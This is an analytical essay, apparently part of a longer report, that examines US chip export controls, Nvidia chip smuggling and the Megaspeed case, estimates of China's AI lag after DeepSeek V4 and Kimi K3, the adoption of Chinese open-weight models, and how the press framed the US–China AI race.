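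Banned chips were available in China. *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* (Swanson and Fu, 2024) described a half-mile electronics market in Shenzhen where a vendor offered to deliver AI chips within two weeks. Representatives of 11 companies told the Times that they sold or transported banned Nvidia chips. One vendor showed a reporter messages about delivering more than 2,000 of the chips for $103 million. According to The Decoder's summary, the Times found no evidence that the chips came directly from Nvidia.

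Smugglers may exaggerate to attract customers, so the messages are stronger evidence than the interviews. That one delivery held about as many chips as the cluster that trained V3. Smuggling on this scale could supply a laboratory like DeepSeek, though that doesn't mean it did. Shipments that outsiders can document are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That total is a minimum because smugglers hide their shipments.

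### Backfire or delay?

Two days after the crash, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. American engineers had less reason to economize because they could solve problems by adding chips, while Chinese engineers had to find efficient methods. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the chips and the methods. Brookings also noted that Chinese companies could get chips on the black market or use chips located in other countries. It advised the US to outrun China by investing at home.

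RAND drew the opposite lesson, that Washington should have acted sooner and should now tighten the rules. It argued that every AI company tries to use less computing power, with or without export controls. If scarcity were the best spur to invention, RAND said, small start-ups would lead the field instead of companies that had spent over $500 million on chips. It added that controls take time to work, and that DeepSeek had got its chips before the controls took full effect.

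CSIS agreed and added that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for another customer, most likely an American one. CSIS called for a crackdown on smuggling and for efforts to stop the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC from producing a good substitute for Nvidia's chips.

RAND and CSIS both described DeepSeek's savings as part of an existing trend, but the trend explains only part of them. RAND estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Meta had released its Llama model only five months before V3, so the trend would account for a saving of about a third, not nine-tenths. Meta's dense design accounts for much of the difference, and some of it probably comes from Chinese engineers having to work around the H800's limits.

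Even so, this is not enough to support Brookings' argument. Scarcity may well have made DeepSeek more efficient, but the controls backfired only if scarcity also left China further ahead than plentiful chips would have. That is unlikely, because finding such savings involves failed experiments, which also use chips. The same problem weakens analysts' claim in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) that K3 underscored the limits of chip controls. K3 does show that the controls had not stopped China from building strong models, but not how much better those models might have been without them.

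### Washington changes its mind

Swanson and Tobin wrote in January 2025 that nobody yet knew what the Trump administration would do. It first stopped sales of the H20 in April, as RAND wanted. Three months later it reversed that decision, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 10 August The New York Times (2025) reported a deal under which Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales in China, which the government was restricting on security grounds.

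In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an improved H100, so it was better than the H800, which critics said Washington had banned too late. A January 2026 rule let officials consider applications case by case instead of presuming they would refuse. The government's share was now 25%, which it collected as a tariff, so the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States on their way to China.

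By 11 May, officials had approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report covered in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

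US approval did not guarantee that the chips would reach China, because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Brookings later quoted a Times headline: "Trump Approved a Nvidia Chip for Sale in China. Beijing Doesn't Want It." AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a November Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission to import most of them.

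That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, but Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending in October. Nvidia may have sold most of the chips earlier. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of its revenue, so sales to China were not why its total sales had doubled. On 17 November the company said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

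### Megaspeed and the rules in late 2026

Meanwhile, the Times was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in its data centres to Chinese firms. *How the NY Times broke its NVIDIA story* (Roush, 2026) excerpts interviews in which Tripp Mickle recalled finding a photograph of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, beside Megaspeed's Alice Huang at a party. For Swanson, the decisive evidence was trade records of huge shipments of Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time, from California to Malaysia. The first article appeared in October 2025.

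In November 2026 the Times reported that a Commerce Department inquiry into Megaspeed had halted a year earlier, after Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators and said one of their superiors had given permission. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), the case moved to the Justice Department, which is conducting a criminal inquiry. This account relies largely on unnamed officials. Jensen Huang resigned that month after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of passing information to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board soon reinstated him.

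A longer investigation followed in December, and The Business Times ran it as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (2026). Nvidia says it had put Megaspeed on a list of blocked customers by summer 2025. But shipping records show that a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia received more than $800 million of Nvidia technology between October 2025 and February 2026. Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026) adds that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 workers checked trade compliance. Huang said the company was expanding its safeguards.

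Records like these are much stronger evidence than Wang's remark about DeepSeek. They prove that the equipment reached Malaysia, but not that anyone moved it from there to China. Chinese companies also didn't need to smuggle chips they could rent. Brookings had noted this loophole in January 2025, but the US government didn't act on it until the week of 16 November 2026, with a rule that TechSpot described in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad*.

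The table gives the position on sales of Nvidia's main AI chips to China at the start of December 2026.

| Chip | US position on sales to China |
|---|---|
| A100 | Barred since October 2022 |
| H100 | Never allowed |
| A800 and H800 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | Halted in April 2025, allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | Allowed with a licence since January 2026, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it |
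| Blackwell | Not allowed |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older chips needed no further limits. Nvidia could therefore resume selling H200s under its existing licences if Beijing let customers buy them.

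## DeepSeek as evidence about the US–China AI race

The argument over chip exports assumes that the United States and China are in a race and that the United States is ahead. In January 2025 the Times published several conclusions about that race: the American lead had shrunk, huge spending on chips mattered less than people had thought, and open-weight development was moving to China. Any of these could be true without the others, and by late 2026 some had held up better than others.

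### What Times writers concluded

The claim about open-weight models was Ion Stoica's warning, which Metz and Tobin quoted in their first news report without endorsing it. The other two claims appear most clearly in Kevin Roose's column, where readers expect the writer's own judgement. Roose wrote that DeepSeek's researchers claimed to have matched the leading American models with a modest number of second-rate chips, by using clever engineering in place of computing power. He also wrote that they had worked in a country that many experts thought was a distant second.

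Roose took this seriously mainly because sceptics had changed their minds. At first some suspected that DeepSeek had fudged its results, that Beijing was spreading propaganda, that the company was hiding banned H100 chips, or that R1 was an American model in disguise. According to Roose, they became worried once they could examine the model. This is a good reason to believe in R1's abilities, but examining the model could not show whether DeepSeek was hiding chips. Roose therefore had better evidence that the American lead was smaller than that computing power mattered less.

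### Tufekci's case against containment

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci drew a more radical conclusion in the Times's opinion pages, arguing that the United States could never have contained AI, least of all by restricting chips. An Australian site titled her essay *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*.

Tufekci argued that governments can't control AI the way they slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, by controlling enriched uranium and watching a small number of specialists. AI expertise is already all over the world, she argued, and a trained model is a file that people can copy endlessly. Some models fit on a USB stick. She therefore thought America could not re-establish its dominance this time, and rejected the popular comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. She wanted the government to secure the country's networks and prepare for companies and governments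 that might use AI to erode people's rights.

Her argument doesn't depend on DeepSeek's claims about cost. She allowed that the company might have understated its spending or hidden some chips, but said that it and others could keep doing whatever it had done. Its weak point is that copying a model is much easier than running it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the Chinese model that alarmed investors in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, too much for any ordinary laptop to run. A company needs many chips to offer such a model to the public or to train its successor. Export controls can make both harder, though they can't stop a published model from spreading.

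DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day before President Trump announced Stargate, a vast data-centre venture. Tufekci, however, wrote that DeepSeek published its paper the day after the announcement, as if the company had timed it as a response.

### How far behind was China in 2026?

DeepSeek released a preview of its long-awaited V4 model on 24 April 2026. Tobin and Metz (2026) covered it for the Times in *DeepSeek’s Sequel Set to Extend China’s Reach in Open-Source A.I*, which DT Next also ran in India as *AI Hegemony*. They wrote that V4 was significantly better at writing code than any other open-source system, according to the testing company Vals AI, but still behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the gap was narrowing. The tests support the ranking, but a single comparison can't show whether the gap is narrowing.

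Chris McGuire took the opposite view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). He saw no evidence in V4 that Chinese companies were closing the gap. DeepSeek's paper described V4's reasoning as comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released about half a year earlier. It put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, which McGuire thought broadly consistent with other estimates of a seven-month American lead. He favours tighter export controls and presented V4 as proof that they work, but the three-to-six-month estimate came from DeepSeek, which had little to gain by exaggerating its lag. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* suggested that DeepSeek might have wanted to lower expectations before outsiders ran their own tests.

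The consultancy Trivium China, in *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026), also found V4 clearly behind the American leaders and was not sure that it beat its Chinese rivals.

CSIS had judged DeepSeek's early models comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, also a lag of roughly half a year. By these estimates, the gap hardly changed in the 15 months between R1 and V4.

Kimi K3 came much closer in mid-July. According to a summary by the Taiwanese news agency CNA, *中國發布最新開源模型Kimi K3* (2026), the Times reported that K3 seemed to have narrowed the gap with better-funded American rivals. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K3 was competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai, listed scores from the launch, including these for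 coding.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| Program Bench | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol can't have been more than about three months old, because McGuire had described GPT-5.5 as new in late April. So K3's lag on the first two tests was very short. K3 also topped a ranking of front-end coding, the work of building what a website's visitors see. O'Brien (2026), in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, quoted the head of Arena, which runs the ranking, as saying that open-source Chinese models were now surpassing closed American ones. Moonshot claimed less, ranking K3 behind both Fable 5 and Sol overall.

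On release day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 would do real work. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so developers could not check by running the model on their own machines.

| Date | What the estimate covers | Estimated Chinese lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | About half a year | Calculated from CSIS's comparison |
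| April 2026 | DeepSeek's V4 | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek |
| April 2026 | Chinese models generally | About 7 months | Council on Foreign Relations |
| May 2026 | The most dangerous cyber abilities | 6 to 12 months | Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on some coding tests | Under 3 months | Calculated from launch scores |

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports Amodei's estimate and contrasts it with K3's arrival ten weeks later. K3 did not prove Amodei wrong, because a model can match its rivals on ordinary programming tests and still be worse at breaking into computer systems. But Amodei supports export controls and runs a company that competes with Moonshot, so his figure needs independent testing as much as Moonshot's scores do.

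### Did scale matter less?

The companies whose models had been taken as evidence that scale mattered less went on to build much larger ones. V3 had 671 billion parameters, V4's Pro version has 1.6 trillion, and K3 has 2.8 trillion. These totals overstate the growth in computing, because each model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts, for example, while V3 used eight of 256 in each layer. DeepSeek also kept making its models more efficient. McGuire said V4 could handle a million tokens of text with a fraction of the computing V3 would have needed.

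The shortages are better evidence that chips still mattered. DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, and Trivium China reported that the company was seeking outside investors for the first time, partly to buy more computing power. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* recounts that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity.

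DeepSeek may also have used American chips to train V4. US officials have asserted that it used smuggled Nvidia Blackwells, and DeepSeek's paper on the model did not name the chips. If the officials are right, V4 is poor evidence of what Chinese companies can do without Nvidia.

Roose was right that engineering could replace some computing power, since DeepSeek showed that a company could reach a given level of ability with fewer chips. Having more chips could still be an advantage, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot ended up short of them.

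### Cheaper and more widely used

China's position looks stronger on price. Michael Horowitz, writing alongside McGuire, put V4's price at less than a quarter of what its American competitors charged, although Moonshot's and Zhipu's models cost even less. But McGuire suspected that government subsidies and distillation helped keep DeepSeek's prices down, so low prices do not necessarily mean that its models are efficient.

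The price difference adds up quickly for AI agents, which produce a lot of text as they carry out long tasks with little supervision. One American executive told the Associated Press that he was comparing prices of a few cents per million output tokens with prices of $30 to $50. At $40 per million, an agent that produced five million tokens would cost $200. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less, so the same job could cost as little as $4.

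Krikorian switched to K3 for much of his daily work within days of its release, according to ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also said it was moving to Chinese models to save money. Tufekci had predicted something like this in early 2025, writing that the real turning point was "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence", AI that was cheap and useful for many purposes. Her forecast has held up better than her claim that controls were futile.

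By July the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese. Axios measured popularity by tokens processed each week. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, though, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most users. The ranking also excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

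Horowitz also pointed out that Chinese models had more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. But nobody can download the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so this compares only the part of the market where American companies compete least. Weekly downloads of Kimi's app tripled from a low base to more than 930,000 in the week after K3's release. About 86,000 of those were in the United States.

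Tobin and Metz wrote in April that Chinese open-source models had made up "a significant share" of global AI use by the end of 2025. The later figures fit that cautious wording, but they don't show that most AI users use a Chinese model.

Stoica's claim has held up best of those in the Times's early coverage. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, and developers from Lagos to Kuala Lumpur chose them because they were cheap enough to experiment with. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu also argued in a Times essay, quoted in The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?*, that Chinese developers had expanded their influence through these models. American companies have begun to respond. Nvidia is expanding its family of open models, and Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, released its first open model in July.

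Publishing a model's weights also partly makes up for the chip shortage, because businesses elsewhere can then run the model on their own chips. The United States could therefore have the most capable models and the most computing power while developers around the world build on Chinese models.

### Chinese state narratives

If many people adopt these models, the content of the models' answers matters. In its 31 January 2025 article on propaganda, The New York Times warned DeepSeek's users that the chatbot's answers would "largely reflect the worldview of the Chinese Communist Party". The article's main evidence was the NewsGuard audit that included the false account of Jimmy Carter's remarks.

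Wang, Sadeghi and Lin (2025), in *Chinese Chatbot Phenom is a Disinformation Machine*, describe NewsGuard's test of DeepSeek's chatbot. They prompted it with 15 false claims from NewsGuard's database, five each about China, Russia and Iran. The chatbot advanced foreign disinformation in 35% of its answers. They judged that 60% of the answers took the Chinese government's perspective, including some to questions that did not mention China. Asked about the false claim that Ukrainians had staged the massacre at Bucha, for example, the chatbot said that the Chinese government did not comment without "conclusive evidence".

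The Times reported that 80% of answers mirrored China's official views, but the figure on NewsGuard's own page is 60%. NewsGuard may have revised its count or defined the category differently, but its own figure is the safer one to use. Neither figure supports the Times's opening warning, because NewsGuard took all its prompts from a collection of known falsehoods. The percentages therefore don't apply to someone who wants help with algebra or a recipe.

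NewsGuard also put three of the claims to ten Western chatbots, and none of the answers supported Beijing's position. Although the test used only three claims, all chosen by NewsGuard, the strong contrast suggests that DeepSeek's answers were not just the ordinary errors that all chatbots make. The Times mentioned those errors and noted that NewsGuard had found ChatGPT similarly prone to disinformation after its release.

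The same article quoted Jack Stubbs of Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, on how quickly China could mobilize people to promote stories of its success. Graphika had found Chinese state-linked accounts celebrating DeepSeek's release as a threat to American dominance. Paul and Nellis (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*, that the accounts belonged to diplomats, embassies and state media, among others, and posted on X, Facebook, Instagram and two Chinese platforms. One YouTube channel resembled those in a network of at least 30 that Australian researchers had identified in 2023.

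Graphika saw a small rise in discussion of DeepSeek on X after 20 January and a much larger one from Friday 24 January. Public accounts of the research don't give the number of state-linked posts or estimate their share of the discussion. By that Friday the Times had published its first article and Americans were downloading the app, so the discussion would probably have grown anyway. Embassies also routinely promote their countries' companies. The finding shows Chinese officials wanted to take advantage of DeepSeek's success, but it is not evidence that they caused the panic.

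### Is "race" the right frame?

Some critics thought the comparison misleading. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, argued that the Sputnik analogy revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. In March 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review made a related complaint that much of the press coverage presented DeepSeek "through a geopolitical lens". CJR also interviewed Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World. It criticized the media in general and did not single out the Times.

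Zhou objected to the assumption that every Chinese business, and even every individual, acts to compete with America. When she looked up DeepSeek's researchers on X, she found them discussing technical problems with researchers at American companies and taking pride in a scientific result. She said Chinese founders mostly wanted to stay out of the technology war because it brought them trouble with regulators in both countries.

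She also described why this framing persists. People in Chinese companies avoid English-language reporters because they expect to end up in a story about the two countries' rivalry. Foreign reporters struggle to get visas, so many work from abroad and have few Chinese sources to balance the analysts in Washington. The Times had some of these difficulties. DeepSeek did not answer its questions in January 2025, and Tobin and Metz reported the V4 story from Taipei and San Francisco.

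The US and China are still rivals, however. Washington restricts chips to slow China down, and V4 runs on Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. But reporters go wrong when they treat "China" as a single competitor. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu compete with one another for the same customers, and in April they were closer to each other than to the American leaders.

In *Digital technology races between China and the US*, Xie and Jiang (2025) tried to measure such framing in 2,106 articles about Chinese digital technology, 1,019 from the Times and 1,087 from the Wall Street Journal. They assigned each article a stance and one main frame.

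| | The Times | Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Competition frame | 38.9% | 56.6% |
| Threat frame | 27.3% | 23.1% |
| Confrontation frame | 26.9% | 17.0% |
| Cooperation frame | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| Negative stance | 27.4% | 13.0% |
| Neutral stance | 66.3% | 83.0% |
| Positive stance | 6.3% | 4.0% |

Articles in the Times were about twice as likely as those in the Journal to be negative, and more than half presented China's technology mainly as a threat or a source of conflict. That doesn't prove bias, since a report on Chinese surveillance could be negative and accurate. Two-thirds of the Times's articles were neutral, and the paper used the cooperation frame more often than the Journal did.

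Xie and Jiang's study can't describe the coverage of DeepSeek because its stated period, 2016 to 2023, ends before the release of R1. The sample seems to stop even earlier, before ChatGPT and the 2022 chip controls, since the yearly counts run only from 2016 to 2020 and add up to all 2,106 articles.

A later study in the journal SAGE Open covers DeepSeek. The researchers used software to label sentences in 27 English-language articles, 14 from Chinese media and 13 from Western media, as positive, neutral or negative. They reported results only for the two groups, not for the Times separately.

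About 65% of the sentiment labels were neutral in both groups. In the Western articles, 27% were negative and 8% positive, compared with 17% and 18% in the Chinese articles. The researchers called the association small, and the labels are a crude guide to attitudes. One of their examples of negative sentiment in Chinese media says DeepSeek overturned the belief that export controls were holding China back, which is not bad news for DeepSeek. A factual report that share prices fell could also count as negative.

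The Times also published articles that did not frame AI as a US–China race. Metz and Tobin described whom DeepSeek hired and why its engineers liked working there, and Tobin and Fu examined how Chinese officials used the chatbot on citizens' cases. In *Silicon Valley has China envy, and that reveals a lot about America*, Yuan (2025) asked what Americans were projecting onto China's success.

The paper's headlines in the summer of 2026 show both approaches. On 20 July it published Metz's "Why Silicon Valley Can't Stop Looking Over Its Shoulder at China", which appears in the reading list of the Hoover Institution's *AI’s Wider Availability Is Good for China* (2026). Five weeks later it published another article by Metz, listed in Hoover's *US Lead in the AI Race with China Is Rapidly Narrowing* (2026). That article was about whether a Chinese laboratory's decision to open a model would test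 the world's cybersecurity, a question that would matter whichever country was ahead.
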